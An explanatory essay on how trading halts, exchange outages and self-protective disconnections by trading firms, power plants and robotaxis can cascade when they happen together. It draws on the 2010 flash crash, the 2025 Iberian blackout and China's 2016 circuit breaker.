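Brugler and Linton (2014) studied the same two months in *Circuit Breakers on the London Stock Exchange*, but separated halts in rising shares from halts in falling ones. After a halt in a falling share, trading conditions improved for other shares in the same sector, with no significant effect outside it. After a halt in a rising share, other shares traded more frequently and their prices became noisier, inside and outside the sector.

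Brugler and Linton suggest that borrowing may explain the difference. Falling prices often bring higher volatility, and lenders then demand more collateral from traders who use borrowed money. Those traders have to sell, which pushes prices down further. Halting trading in the most volatile share for a few minutes might interrupt this process. They did not test this explanation. The later average of 7 percent also combines halts triggered by price rises with those triggered by falls.

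### Why American studies found more disturbance

Cui and Gozluklu (2016), in *Intraday Rallies and Crashes*, studied 54 trading halts in the shares of large US companies between June 2010 and March 2013, under the first American rule for halting single shares. They left out halts around scheduled company announcements and looked at shares that arbitrage traders were likely to trade together with the halted one. These were shares whose returns moved closely with those of the halted share after adjusting for the overall market, or whose prices had followed a similar path over the previous year. When the prices of such a pair drift apart, arbitrage traders often bet that they will come back together.

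During the halts, trading volume in the related shares was about 28 percent higher than on surrounding days, and volatility was about 25 percent higher. Some of this could have reflected a busy day across the market, so Cui and Gozluklu also compared the related shares with others of similar price and company size that had no link to the halted share. By this comparison, the increases in volume and volatility were each about 14 percent. Prices of the related shares also moved during the halts, though far less than those of the halted shares.

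Spreads on other securities did not change significantly overall, but they widened when no news explained the halt. In one case, a mistaken trade at $99,999.09 halted trading in shares of the oil company Anadarko, which had been priced at $38.64. Without an explanation for such a jump, a dealer in another share cannot tell whether its cause also affects that share.

*The information content of trading halts* (Jiang, McInish and Upson, 2009), an older study of a different kind of halt, found a clearer rise in trading costs. It examined NYSE halts, which stopped trading in a share when important company news was due or when buy and sell orders were badly out of balance. While a share was halted, spreads on related companies in the same industry widened substantially, and each trade moved their prices further. Yet the number of trades and the quantity that traders offered at the best prices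 also rose. Investors with a view on the news can still act on it by trading a related company, and a market maker in that company will charge more if those investors may know more than the market maker does.

The three results conflict less than they appear to, because each study uses a different comparison. Brugler and colleagues compare what happens when a share moves sharply and halts with what happens when a share moves almost as sharply but keeps trading. Cui and Gozluklu compare shares related to a halted one with unrelated shares, so their 14 percent includes the effect of the price jump as well as the halt. In their data, volume in the related shares had already risen before the halt began, which suggests that the jump started at least part of the disturbance.

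The studies also include different kinds of shares. The London average covers hundreds of companies, most of which have little to do with the halted one, while the American studies selected the companies most likely to react. A halt could therefore strongly affect a few closely related companies and still slightly calm the market as a whole.

The halts also had different triggers. The American rule of 2010 was triggered only by sudden moves, which usually meant that something unusual had happened to one company. The main London limit was also triggered by gradual moves in a generally volatile market. During the NYSE's news halts, traders knew that information was coming and that some people might already have it.

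None of these studies covers a morning like 24 August 2015. Brugler and colleagues say that their results might differ in a market under severe stress, and they mention reports that the futures halt left traders unsure where shares would open. Nearly all traders use the main index future as a signal, so halting it matters more than halting one company's shares, which are a minor signal for most other traders.

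### When an exchange fails

An exchange outage is an involuntary halt, usually caused by a software fault unrelated to the value of the securities. Researchers can therefore compare trading before and during the outage without having to find near-halts. Other venues often trade the same shares and could in principle take over the trading.

Degryse, Hagströmer and Landsberg (2025), in *Market Fragmentation*, studied 12 outages between 2018 and 2024 at the main exchanges for shares in several European countries. Most lasted between one and five hours. Rival venues stayed open throughout, but trading in the affected shares fell by 96 percent, from about €12 billion to €0.5 billion. Quoted spreads on the rivals widened from 0.13 percent of the share price to 1.46 percent. Effective spreads, the cost of a completed trade, were about twice as high as usual.

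Measurements from other outages, which Degryse and colleagues collected for comparison, vary widely:

| Exchange that stopped | Change in spreads for the affected shares |
|---|---|
| NYSE, July 2015 | Effective spread up 17 percent |
| Direct Edge, a US exchange with no listings of its own | No significant change |
| Chi-X Australia, June 2014 | Spread down 28 percent |
| Euronext, October 2020 | Quoted spread up 260 percent |
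| 12 European outages, 2018–2024, including Euronext's | Effective spread up 110 percent |

Direct Edge and Chi-X were secondary venues, so when they stopped, traders still had the price from the main exchange. The European outages removed that price. The NYSE is also the main exchange for its shares, but spreads widened only a little when it stopped. A likely reason is that the American system continuously combines quotes from all exchanges into a national best price, so traders and their software could keep trading without the NYSE.

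European shares also trade on several venues, but dividing trade among them did not help during the outage. Degryse and colleagues found that quoted spreads widened by an additional 0.125 percentage points for the third of shares whose trading was most divided among venues before the outage. Having a large rival venue made no difference either, even where it normally handled at least 22 percent of trading in a share.

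Smart order routers, programs that send each order to the venue with the best price, did not help either. Shares whose trading showed more signs of such routing suffered more during outages. Degryse and colleagues cite a report by the Australian regulator, which found that brokers' systems depended on data from the failed exchange and that brokers had few arrangements for sending orders elsewhere. A link between venues can therefore stop working when one of them fails.

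The loss of liquidity was almost twice as large in outages that prevented the opening auction as in other outages, because traders had no agreed price that included the overnight news. Very large trades, which European rules allow even when the main exchange is closed, stopped completely. This suggests that many traders stayed away by choice.

Rival exchanges' liquidity may also depend on the main exchange more than it seems to. Richard Parsons of the broker Instinet Europe told The TRADE that much of it comes from arbitrage traders, whose orders disappear when the main exchange stops because they have nothing to compare the rivals' prices with. Losing such professional traders can hurt a market even if the exchange keeps running. In May 2023, a partial outage cut off only the liquidity providers at a large European exchange. Trading volumes fell and costs rose, according to FIA EPTA's *New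 paper highlights the role of liquidity providers in efficient markets* (2024). FIA EPTA is a trade association for such firms, so it has an interest in the result.

In older outages, rival European venues sometimes kept trading. BATS Europe, one such venue, found that during a 2011 outage at Euronext, the alternative venues traded at about their usual volumes and continued to form good prices, according to Mondo Visione. They did not gain much of the trade that Euronext lost.

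Finextra's *Following LSE glitch, Bats Europe calls for market outage protocol* describes a more striking contrast, reported by BATS, between two outages at the London Stock Exchange in the same month. On 9 November, trading on rival venues rose nearly to the level normally expected from all the exchanges together. On 26 November, little trading moved to them. BATS blamed the London exchange for switching its system into auction mode during the second outage. The exchange continued to publish data that did not reflect real offers, and trading programs treated the data as genuine. BATS stood to gain from any trade that moved, but its explanation is plausible, because nothing prompts a program to send orders elsewhere if it registers the main exchange as open.

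### Which prices other markets depend on

Government bonds provide a clearer test of whether traders lose a signal, a hedge or both. Futures on euro-area government bonds trade only on Eurex, while the bonds trade on many platforms. In *Outages in sovereign bond markets*, Kerssenfischer and Helmus examined two days in 2020, 14 April and 1 July, when a fault stopped Eurex for several hours but the bonds could still trade.

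On MTS, a platform where dealers trade bonds with one another, firm quotes for German, French and Spanish bonds almost vanished. Quotes for Italian bonds, which trade mainly on MTS, held up better, but the quoted amount still fell by more than half. Data companies that publish estimated bond prices kept showing old ones. The remaining trades in German bonds took place at yields far from those that other German bonds implied. By this measure, mispricing was at least comparable to that at the height of the March 2020 market turmoil.

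Kerssenfischer and Helmus could see who was behind each trade. Dealers, mostly large banks, withdrew the most, yet their remaining trades were fairly priced. They evidently still knew what the bonds were worth, and had mainly lost the ability to hedge their purchases with futures. Their clients, such as investment funds and insurers, had lost both the price signal from futures and the dealers they usually traded through. These clients then traded directly with each other, often at poor prices.

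The effect ran almost entirely in one direction. When bond platforms failed in 2010, 2015 and 2019, futures liquidity barely changed, although the 2015 and 2019 failures reduced trading volume. If arbitrage were the main link between the two markets, a failure in either should harm the other. The results fit better with the theory that bond dealers rely on futures prices for information much more than futures dealers rely on bond prices.

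A market can stay liquid when another market that strongly influences its prices stops trading. American bond prices have a large effect on European ones, but Kerssenfischer and Helmus found that outages on the main US futures exchange did not reduce liquidity in European futures, nor did Eurex outages reduce it in American futures. Dealers in each region seem not to need a live price from the other to provide liquidity.

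### The CME outage of November 2025

CME Group runs the main markets for many kinds of futures, so its failure on 27 November 2025 removed price signals from several markets at once. The cooling system failed at the data centre that houses its computers, and trading stopped for about ten hours (Doherty, Almeida and colleagues, 2025, *Worldwide markets roiled by data-center snafu in Chicago suburb*). An average of more than 26 million contracts a day had traded on CME in the previous month. Thomas Texier, head of clearing at the broker Marex, said there were few alternative venues for the main contracts.

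Firms that relied on CME's prices had to estimate prices themselves or stop trading. Finance Magnates' *CME to Resume Trading, but the Outage Left Brokers ‘Flying Blind’* reports that the broker CMC Markets used its own data and calculations for some products and supplied prices to other brokers. One of CMC's managers said this meant taking "a lot of unnecessary risk". Saxo Bank, XTB and eToro instead stopped trading in a range of products. Spreads on gold briefly widened to more than 20 times their normal level.

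The outage also affected markets that were still open. Some dealers in immediate currency trades normally base their prices on CME futures, and at least one withdrew its prices entirely, according to *CME futures outage caused FX spot pricing problems*. A portfolio manager told Doherty and colleagues that trading in US government bonds was "noticeably thinner and wider", meaning fewer offers and larger spreads. Trading is always quiet the day after Thanksgiving, so the outage was probably not the only reason.

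Traders in shares usually look at index futures to judge the market before it opens, but that morning they used exchange-traded funds as a partial substitute, as Interactive Brokers describes. On 24 August 2015, by contrast, the funds were in trouble, and the E-mini was the better guide once it reopened. Which security can replace a missing signal depends on which others are still trading normally.

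Expectations about how long the outage would last also mattered. CME had a backup site near New York but decided not to switch to it, because early information suggested that the problem would be brief. It then repeatedly told clients to expect a repair in the "near term". Traders who expect the main market to return within minutes have little reason to set up trading elsewhere, so each new assurance may have kept them waiting longer.

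Liquidity did not recover as soon as the exchange reopened. Doherty and colleagues report that some market makers held back until they were sure the fault would not recur. In the European outages that Degryse and colleagues studied, liquidity remained below normal for up to two hours after the main exchange reopened. Three of those exchanges had failed again within minutes of reopening, so the caution was reasonable.

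## Self-protective stops that happen together

It is usually sensible for a trading firm to stop when it no longer trusts its data, or for a power station to disconnect when the voltage gets dangerously high. The rest of the system can normally cover for one such stop, but not when the same event makes the other firms or stations stop too.

Suppose five firms each stop trading on one day in 100. If their reasons are unrelated, all five will stop on the same day about once in 10 billion days. If they all react to the same fall in prices, they will stop together on one day in 100. Each firm's record looks the same in both cases, so nobody can detect the danger by examining the firms one at a time.

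### The futures market on 6 May 2010

The flash crash of 2010 consisted of two separate collapses in liquidity, the first in index futures and the second in individual shares. The staffs of the SEC and the futures regulator, the CFTC, published the official findings that September, and the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* includes them. Berman (2010), a senior adviser at the SEC, explained in *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash* how the investigators reached those findings.

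That morning, buy orders waiting in the E-Mini order book totaled about 100,000 contracts. The total shrank to fewer than 50,000 by mid-afternoon. At 2:32 p.m. a large investor began selling 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its shares against a further fall. It used a program with a target selling rate of 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume and no limit on price or time.

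Volume was a poor guide to how much the market could absorb. Fast trading firms bought many of the contracts and soon resold them, often to one another, which raised the volume without adding buyers who wanted to keep them. If such reselling doubles the volume from 10,000 contracts a minute to 20,000, a program of this kind doubles its sales from 900 to 1,800. According to the staff report, fast firms traded more than 27,000 contracts in one 14-second period but bought only about 200 more than they sold.

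By 2:40 p.m. buy orders had fallen to 15,000 contracts, and about four minutes later to only about 1,000. The price fell about 5 percent in five minutes. Yet the number of orders very close to the current price had stayed steady for most of the afternoon, and the gap between buying and selling prices remained narrow even as prices dropped. A trader or automatic rule watching only that gap would have had no warning.

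The Chicago exchange's five-second pause began at 2:45:28. The staff report found that selling pressure eased and buying interest grew during the pause, and prices rose after it. The investor's program kept selling and sold about half of its contracts after 2:45, while the price was recovering, so its sales alone cannot explain the fall. In Berman's account, the order caused harm mainly by changing how other traders behaved, an effect that took several minutes to spread.

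### The second crisis, in individual shares

Individual share prices reached their worst levels after the futures price had started to recover. To find out why, SEC teams of 20 or more people spent the summer interviewing market makers, fast trading firms, brokers and exchanges.

Many firms said they had pulled back because prices were moving too fast and they were reaching their own limits on position size, risk, losses or computer capacity. They also could not tell whether the prices on their screens were real. They had reason to pull back either way, because they could not trade safely on wrong data and did not necessarily want to trade even if the data were right.

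Some firms quoted wider spreads, some offered to trade fewer shares, and a significant number withdrew completely. According to the staff report, a single firm may leave without much effect on the market, but a liquidity crisis can develop if many leave at the same time. Berman reports that just 17 high-frequency firms, which trade by computer in fractions of a second, accounted for 40 to 50 percent of the dollar volume in shares that day. Their activity dropped considerably after 2:45.

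Investors' market orders kept arriving after the serious offers were gone, so the best price available was sometimes a stub quote. A stub quote is a placeholder, such as an offer to buy at one cent, that a market maker posts to meet a duty to quote and doesn't expect anyone to accept. According to the staff report, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices more than 60 percent away from the securities' values moments earlier.

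Even Procter & Gamble, a very large company, had too few buyers for its shares, which were down 23 percent at one point and 36 percent a minute later. Berman estimated that about $25 million of buying at the first price would have prevented the further drop. The shares rose more than 25 percent in the next five minutes.

The investigators had expected to hear much in the interviews about two other problems: the New York Stock Exchange's slow mode, and the fact that several exchanges had stopped sending orders to NYSE Arca. The firms that had withdrawn said neither had prevented them from trading, because they had their own connections and price data from each exchange. They had noticed the slow-downs mainly as a sign of a very volatile market. The staff report concluded that the slow-downs did not play a dominant role.

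This evidence is limited because the firms were explaining their own withdrawals one to three months later and had a reason to present them as prudent. They were also the best equipped to get around a slow exchange, so the slow-downs may have hampered smaller firms more. But the order data support the main point, since they show that liquidity in shares collapsed only after the collapse in futures.

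Berman thought the firms' pauses did harm because they did not happen at the same time or in the same way. He compared the market to a stadium, where everyone can see if all stand or all sit, but not if half stand and half sit. His view seems to contradict the idea that stopping together is the problem. The exchange's pause in the E-Mini stopped everyone together and caused no absurd prices.

The two views are compatible because the pauses affected demand differently. The exchange's pause stopped both buyers and sellers, so no order had to trade during it. The firms' own pauses removed the traders who normally take the other side, while everyone else's orders kept arriving. Stopping together is therefore much safer if the demand on the stopped participants stops too. An exchange can stop that demand for a few minutes, but a power grid cannot.

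### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

On 28 April 2025 the grids of Spain and Portugal collapsed, and more than 50 million people lost power. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, convened a panel of 49 experts to investigate. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing on the panel's conclusions, describes the event as the first European blackout caused by overvoltage, meaning voltage above the permitted range.

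The mechanism depends on reactive power, which flows back and forth between the grid and the equipment connected to it without delivering net energy. Equipment raises the voltage around it by supplying reactive power and lowers it by absorbing reactive power. A lightly loaded transmission line supplies reactive power, so voltage tends to rise when the line carries less power.

Most wind and solar plants in Spain absorbed reactive power in a fixed ratio to their output, whatever the voltage was. When a plant's output fell, it absorbed less reactive power and the voltage rose, and when it disconnected, it absorbed none. Each generator that disconnected to protect itself from high voltage therefore raised the voltage for those still connected.

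Some earlier measures had brought the grid closer to this point. In the half hour before the collapse, power flows and voltages had twice begun to swing back and forth. Operators in Spain and France stopped the swings by reducing exports and reconnecting lines, which worked but left the lines more lightly loaded and raised the voltage. The final 90 seconds went as follows, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* and, for the last entry, Digital Substation:

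| Time (p.m.) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 | Voltage begins to rise in many places, while large renewable plants reduce output by about 500 MW |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects and cuts off 355 MW of generation |
| 12:33:16 | Two substations near Badajoz lose 727 MW of solar generation |
| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in several provinces disconnect, removing another 928 MW |
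| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France, a direct-current line, disconnects |
| 12:33:29 | The blackout is complete |

Digital Substation reports that at least ten of the generator disconnections broke the applicable rules. Some plants disconnected as soon as the voltage crossed their limit, without the delay that would have let a brief spike pass. Some measured the voltage somewhere other than the point where they connected to the grid.

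Even if every plant had followed the Spanish rules, the voltage margin would have been very small. The rules allowed the main grid to reach 435 kilovolts (kV) at times, compared with 420 kV in most of Europe, but required generators to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on when the plant had entered service. Some plants could therefore legally disconnect while the grid was still within its permitted voltage range.

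Large numbers of small solar installations, many on roofs, also disconnected. Grid operators could neither see nor control most of them. Data from two manufacturers of inverters, the devices that connect solar panels to the grid, show that more of these installations disconnected as the voltage on the main grid rose.

Operators had large coils, called shunt reactors, that could have absorbed more reactive power, but only about 58 percent of their capacity in Spain was connected at 12:32. Staff had switched some of them off minutes earlier, when the swings briefly pushed the voltage down, and did not have enough time to reconnect them by hand. The panel's simulations indicate that a larger reserve of reactive power could have prevented the cascade. Additional heavy rotating generators, which help a grid resist changes in frequency, would not have kept Spain and Portugal in step with the rest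 of Europe.

The panel attributes the blackout to a combination of causes, including the disconnections and conventional power stations that gave less voltage support than the rules required. The disconnections explain why a local voltage problem became a national one within seconds. The operators had calculated that morning that the grid met the N-1 criterion, but that criterion tests one probable loss at a time, and these losses were not independent.

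### Why load shedding did not help

Automatic load shedding worked as designed in Spain and Portugal but did not stop the collapse. It responds to low frequency, which is a sign of too little generation. By the time the frequency fell, generators were disconnecting because of high voltage, and cutting off customers does not lower voltage.

Load shedding can even raise voltage, because disconnected customers no longer draw power through the lines and some of their equipment no longer absorbs reactive power. ENTSO-E does not list load shedding as a cause of the blackout. Its summary of causes does include a further loss of reactive power absorption by customers and generators, but it does not specify how much of that loss, if any, was due to shedding. The panel also warns that load shedding often disconnects solar panels along with nearby customers, which removes generation when the grid needs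 it. It recommends emergency plans that can respond to fast changes in voltage.

Other self-protective stops helped contain the damage. Protective equipment disconnected the lines at the French border, which kept the disturbance from spreading deeper into Europe, according to T&D World's *The Iberian Outage*. The same kind of device spread the failure inside Spain, but at the border it protected a much larger grid that had enough headroom. Controlled islanding uses this kind of separation deliberately to limit failures.

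Three weeks later, high voltage blacked out North Macedonia. ENTSO-E (2026) found that the country's grid had been operating above its 420 kV limit. The high voltage disconnected all the transformers between the 400 kV network and the 110 kV network below it, so none were left to back up the others.

### Robotaxis that stop to ask for help

Driverless taxis can also make self-protective stops. Philip Koopman, an expert on automated vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, explains in IMPO's *Waymos Caused Chaos During San Francisco Power Outage* that when these cars cannot work out what to do, they generally stop and ask a person for remote help. One waiting car is a minor nuisance, but many waiting at once can block the streets and overload the people who help them.

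On 20 December 2025 a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, operated hundreds of cars in the city. Some stopped before intersections with their hazard lights on, and others stopped in the middle, forcing drivers to swerve around them (Fortune, 2025). Waymo then paused its service.

Waymo's cars treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops, where drivers take turns, but occasionally a car asks for confirmation before it crosses. Waymo said its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the San Francisco power cut, but that the outage caused a "concentrated spike" in these requests and slowed responses, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi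 risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also disrupted mobile phone networks. This may have made remote help harder to reach.

Suppose, as an invented example, that 20 people answer the cars' requests and each request takes one person 30 seconds, so together they can answer 40 a minute. At 30 requests a minute, cars wait very little. At 60 a minute, 200 cars are waiting after ten minutes, and the next one to ask will wait five minutes. A check that works well on an ordinary day can therefore fail when every car needs it at once. Koopman called the incident an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars, because the company could not help so many of them at the same time.

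A few days later, Waymo announced that it would update its software to handle power cuts better, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025). Several other mass stoppages with different causes followed in 2026.

The largest of these stops happened in the Chinese city of Wuhan on 31 March. More than 100 cars from Apollo Go, a robotaxi service run by the technology company Baidu, stopped at about the same time, and some passengers remained inside for up to 90 minutes. *Over 100 Self-Driving Robotaxis Stop Working Simultaneously* (Spooky, 2026), an article on a website for curiosities, reports this, citing the city's traffic police, but gives no established cause. The cars may have stopped to protect themselves from something they all detected, or they may have shared a fault.

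On 4 July, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in heavy traffic after the fireworks in San Francisco. The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic* reports that some ran out of battery power and needed towing. Popa (2026), in *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*, adds that the cars blocked traffic. The traffic jam was the shared trigger, and a car that ran out of power in it became another obstacle.

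Waymo handled a flood on 18 November differently. It tracked the storm in advance and took some cars off the road before pausing the whole service at about 11 a.m., according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*. One car still blocked a flooded intersection and another broke down. The two incidents are too different to test the method fairly, but returning cars to their depots early leaves fewer that could block a street.

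### What happens when the limits differ

A simple model shows when it helps to give participants different limits. Ten participants face the same stress, which could be a voltage or the size of a price fall. Each stops when the stress reaches its own limit, and each stop changes the stress for the others by d points, where d is negative if stopping relieves the stress and positive if it adds to it.

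Suppose that the limits are g points apart, and that the stress would slowly rise to r points above the lowest limit if nobody stopped. After k stops, the stress is r + kd points above the lowest limit, while the next participant's limit is kg points above it. The stops end when the first number is smaller than the second, which requires

k > r/(g − d)

If g is greater than d, the number of stops is the smallest whole number that meets the condition above, up to a maximum of ten. Otherwise, each stop pushes the stress to the next participant's limit until all ten have stopped.

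| Limits of the ten participants | Each stop removes 3 points; stress would peak at 100 | Each stop adds 3 points; stress would peak at 93 |
|---|---|---|
| All at 95 | All ten stop | None stop |
| 91, 92, 93 and so on up to 100 | Three stop | All ten stop |
| 91, 95, 99 and so on up to 127 | Two stop | Three stop |

When stopping relieves the stress, it helps to give participants different limits. With identical limits, all ten participants stop as soon as the stress reaches 95, although two or three stops would have been enough. Europe's power grids already use different limits during a power shortage, shedding load in steps.

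When each stop adds to the stress on the remaining participants, as it did among the withdrawing traders of 2010 and the Spanish generators of 2025, slightly different limits can make matters worse. The most cautious participant stops at a level of stress that the whole group could have survived, and this pushes the next one past its limit. Different limits help only if the gaps between them are larger than the stress that each stop adds.

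The model also assumes that stress rises slowly enough for each stop to take effect before the next participant reacts. If the stress jumps to 100, all ten participants in the middle row stop at once, even where each stop relieves the stress. Different limits cannot stagger the stops in that case, but different waiting times can. In Spain, 928 MW disconnected within about two seconds, so any staggering would have had to work very quickly.

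Identical limits often arise unintentionally. Power plants follow the same rulebook or keep the same manufacturer's settings, as did the small generators that disconnected together during the European grid split of 2006. AI agents built on one model may also react to the same input in the same way.

### Ride-through rules and who pays for them

A ride-through rule requires a participant to keep running while a disturbance stays within set limits. For a power plant, the rule specifies a range of voltage or frequency and how long the plant must stay connected at each level. Outside those limits, the plant may still disconnect to protect itself. In the model, the rule raises the lowest stopping limits, so the most cautious participant no longer starts the cascade.

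A rule that plants must stay connected up to a set voltage works only if the grid normally stays well below that voltage. After the Iberian blackout, the panel recommended that Spain keep its main grid between 380 and 420 kV, the usual European range. Plants would have to stay connected up to 435 kV, so this would leave a margin of at least 15 kV where there had sometimes been none. The panel also recommended ride-through rules for small solar installations. It wanted more renewable plants to adjust their reactive power to the voltage, because a plant that stays connected but reacts the wrong way can still add to the problem.

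Some Spanish plants broke existing requirements, so writing a rule is not enough. The panel recommends that grid operators check the settings of protective equipment and investigate unexpected disconnections on ordinary days. A plant that disconnects too early on such a day does little harm, and the cause may be a setting that many other plants share. These recommendations are voluntary.

An owner who keeps a plant connected during high voltage risks damage to its equipment or must pay more for sturdier equipment, while most of the benefit goes to others. An owner acting alone therefore has reason to choose a cautious voltage limit for disconnecting. The Spanish rules did little to change this, since conventional power stations faced no financial penalty for failing to provide the required voltage support. But setting the limit too high also puts the whole grid at risk, because a damaged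 plant may be out of service for months, whereas one that disconnects unharmed can soon help to restore power.

The fall in Procter & Gamble shares gives an idea of what it can cost a firm to keep trading in a falling market. A firm that bought at a 23 percent discount paid $77 for stock that had been worth $100. A minute later the stock was worth $64, a loss of about 17 percent. Five minutes after that, it was worth more than $80 and the firm was ahead. Staying in the market would have been profitable, but only for a firm with enough capital and loose enough risk limits to survive the first minute, and nobody could have known at the time that the price would recover.

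For robotaxis, someone other than the participant may bear the risk. A car that crosses a dark intersection without waiting for confirmation keeps the street clear, but a mistake can injure a pedestrian. The successful crossings in San Francisco suggest that the cars could handle most of these decisions, though they are weak evidence about the cases in which the cars asked for help. Koopman argues that after a failure in a power cut, regulators should require proof that robotaxis can cope with an earthquake, when stopped cars could block fire engines and ambulances.

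## How the expectation of a halt changes behaviour

Traders who expect a halt may hurry to sell, which pushes the price closer to the threshold. Where this magnet effect exists, a market circuit breaker helps cause the falls it is meant to interrupt.

### Why a trader might sell early

Suppose a trader wants to sell a block of shares and would normally spread the sale over several hours. Selling everything now costs her c, because a large order pushes the price down. If a halt arrives before she finishes, she has to keep the remaining shares until trading resumes, and she expects that to cost her L. If p is the probability that the halt comes first, she should sell now when

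pL > c

The cost L depends on how long the halt lasts. Suppose a market opens for four hours a day and typically moves 3 percent in that time. Random price moves grow with the square root of time, so a typical move over 15 minutes is about 0.75 percent. If selling in a hurry costs 0.5 percent and the trader uses the typical move as her estimate of L, she sells early to avoid a 15-minute halt only if its probability is above two in three. For a whole-day closure, the threshold falls to one in six.

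Her sale also lowers the price, which raises p for everyone else. Others may then sell too, and the selling either dies out or pushes the price to the threshold. But some traders may instead hold back when a pause is near, and bargain hunters may step in. Researchers call this a cooling-off effect.

Subrahmanyam (1994), in *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility*, used a model with two trading periods to develop the argument for a magnet effect. Some traders have to trade for reasons unrelated to news, such as a need for cash. Without a circuit breaker, they split their orders between the periods. With one, they bring orders forward when the price is near the trading limit, which makes prices swing more and a halt more likely.

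Subrahmanyam also considered a large market and a smaller "satellite" market that halt together. Some traders move to the satellite. Liquidity and price swings increase there and decrease in the large market. Someone who watched only the large market might credit the circuit breaker with calming prices when part of the trading had moved to the satellite.

Traders can also rush to sell when they do not expect a halt. In *Circuit breakers and market runs*, Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter (2024) compare such a rush to a bank run, in which people hurry to withdraw their money because they expect others to do the same. A rush just before a halt therefore does not by itself show that the expectation of a halt caused it.

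### A model of trading before a closure

Subrahmanyam's traders have to trade whatever the price, but *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and Wang, 2017) shows that a magnet effect can also arise among investors who choose how much to hold. In the paper's model, two groups, optimists and pessimists, trade a share and a riskless bond. The share makes a single payment at the end of the day, and the groups disagree about how large it will be. Everyone sees the same news and trading costs nothing, so there is no market failure for a halt to correct. If the price falls 5 percent below its opening price, trading stops for the rest of the day.

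Without the circuit breaker, the share price S is a weighted average of what the two groups think the share is worth:

S = 1 / (w₁/S₁ + w₂/S₂)

Here S₁ and S₂ are the prices that would apply if only optimists or only pessimists existed, and w₁ and w₂ are the two groups' fractions of total wealth. The optimists borrow from the pessimists to buy extra shares, which is safe because they can sell a little whenever the price falls.

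Once the market closes, the optimists can no longer sell, and a large enough fall could wipe out anyone who had borrowed. They therefore have to repay their loans by the time of the closure. The price has to fall all the way to S₂ for the pessimists to take over the extra shares, no matter how little of the wealth the pessimists own.

In the main example, the optimists start with 90 percent of the wealth, and the pessimists expect the payment to grow by 2 percentage points less over a day than the optimists do. With three quarters of the day left, the pessimists value the share about 1.5 percent lower than the optimists do. If the price approaches the threshold then, the optimists still own about four fifths of the wealth, so without a circuit breaker the price would be only about 0.3 percent below the optimists' valuation. The circuit breaker lowers the price by a further 1.2 percent.

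This extra drop grows as the price nears the threshold, so each piece of bad news moves the price more than it otherwise would. At the threshold, volatility reaches 6 percent a day, compared with a peak of about 3.2 percent without a circuit breaker. The effect is weaker late in the day because a halt would lock investors in for less time.

Chen and colleagues measure the magnet effect as how much a circuit breaker increases the probability that the price reaches the threshold within the next 10, 30 or 90 minutes. The increase is negligible far from the threshold and grows as the price falls. It shrinks very close to the threshold, because the price would probably reach it even without a circuit breaker. A regulator who relies on price records from before a circuit breaker existed will therefore underestimate how often the breaker will halt trading. Tighter thresholds make very large daily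 price ranges rarer, but they can increase volatility within the day.

These numbers depend heavily on the assumption that news can move the final payment by any amount, so no borrowing is safe during a closure. The 2017 paper also tests a version in which the payment cannot fall below about half its starting value. In that version, the results hold when the optimists own 30 or 60 percent of the wealth. They reverse at 90 percent, the figure in the main example, and the circuit breaker raises prices and lowers volatility.

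In the published version, Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) also predict that trading volume jumps near the threshold and that returns become negatively skewed (large falls become more likely relative to large rises). They find that a circuit breaker can make investors as a whole better or worse off. It stops some investors from passing risk to others more willing to bear it, but it also stops investors with mistaken beliefs from losing more money. This protection is tiny in the 2017 example. Investors with correct beliefs hold an average of 90.36 percent of the wealth at the end of the day if there is a circuit breaker, and 90.43 percent if there isn't.

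Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* describes a test of the model using trades in E-mini futures from 2013 to 2020. As the market came closer to a threshold, volatility rose at an increasing rate, trading volume rose, and returns became more negatively skewed. These results fit the model, but a market close to a threshold has already fallen a long way, and such markets tend to be volatile with or without a circuit breaker.

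Observations very close to the threshold are also rare. From 2013, when the current American rules were introduced, to early 2021, the S&P 500 fell by 6 percent or more on only five days, all in March 2020, according to the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021).

### China's four days with a circuit breaker

In the summer of 2015, the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, lost 45 percent in three months. The securities regulator responded with a market-wide circuit breaker, which took effect on 1 January 2016. A rise or fall of 5 percent from the previous close would halt trading for 15 minutes, and a move of 7 percent would halt it for the rest of the day.

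On Monday 4 January, the first trading day of the year, the index reached the 5 percent threshold at 1:12 p.m. and trading halted for 15 minutes. By 1:33 p.m. the index had fallen 7 percent, and the market closed. Bloomberg's *China's seven-minute selling frenzy that shook global markets* (2016) reports that trading volume in those last minutes was the highest of the day. It quotes a sales trader who said that investors "rushed to the door" because they feared a further fall.

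The next day the regulator defended the rule, saying the market needed time to adapt, according to SHINE's *Circuit breaker may have exacerbated markets plunge*. On Thursday 7 January, the index fell 5 percent by 9:42 a.m. and 7 percent by 9:58, about a minute after trading resumed. The market was open for just 14 minutes that day, not counting the pause, according to the World Economic Forum's *What just happened to China's stock markets?* (2016). BOFIT (2016), a research institute of the Bank of Finland, reports that share prices had by then fallen 12 percent in Shanghai and 15 percent in Shenzhen since the end of December. The regulator suspended the rule that evening.

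Deng Ge, spokesman for the China Securities Regulatory Commission, said China's stock market circuit breaker was "not the main reason for the market slump" but had done more harm than good (Fortune, 2016). Analysts said its two thresholds were too low and too close together.

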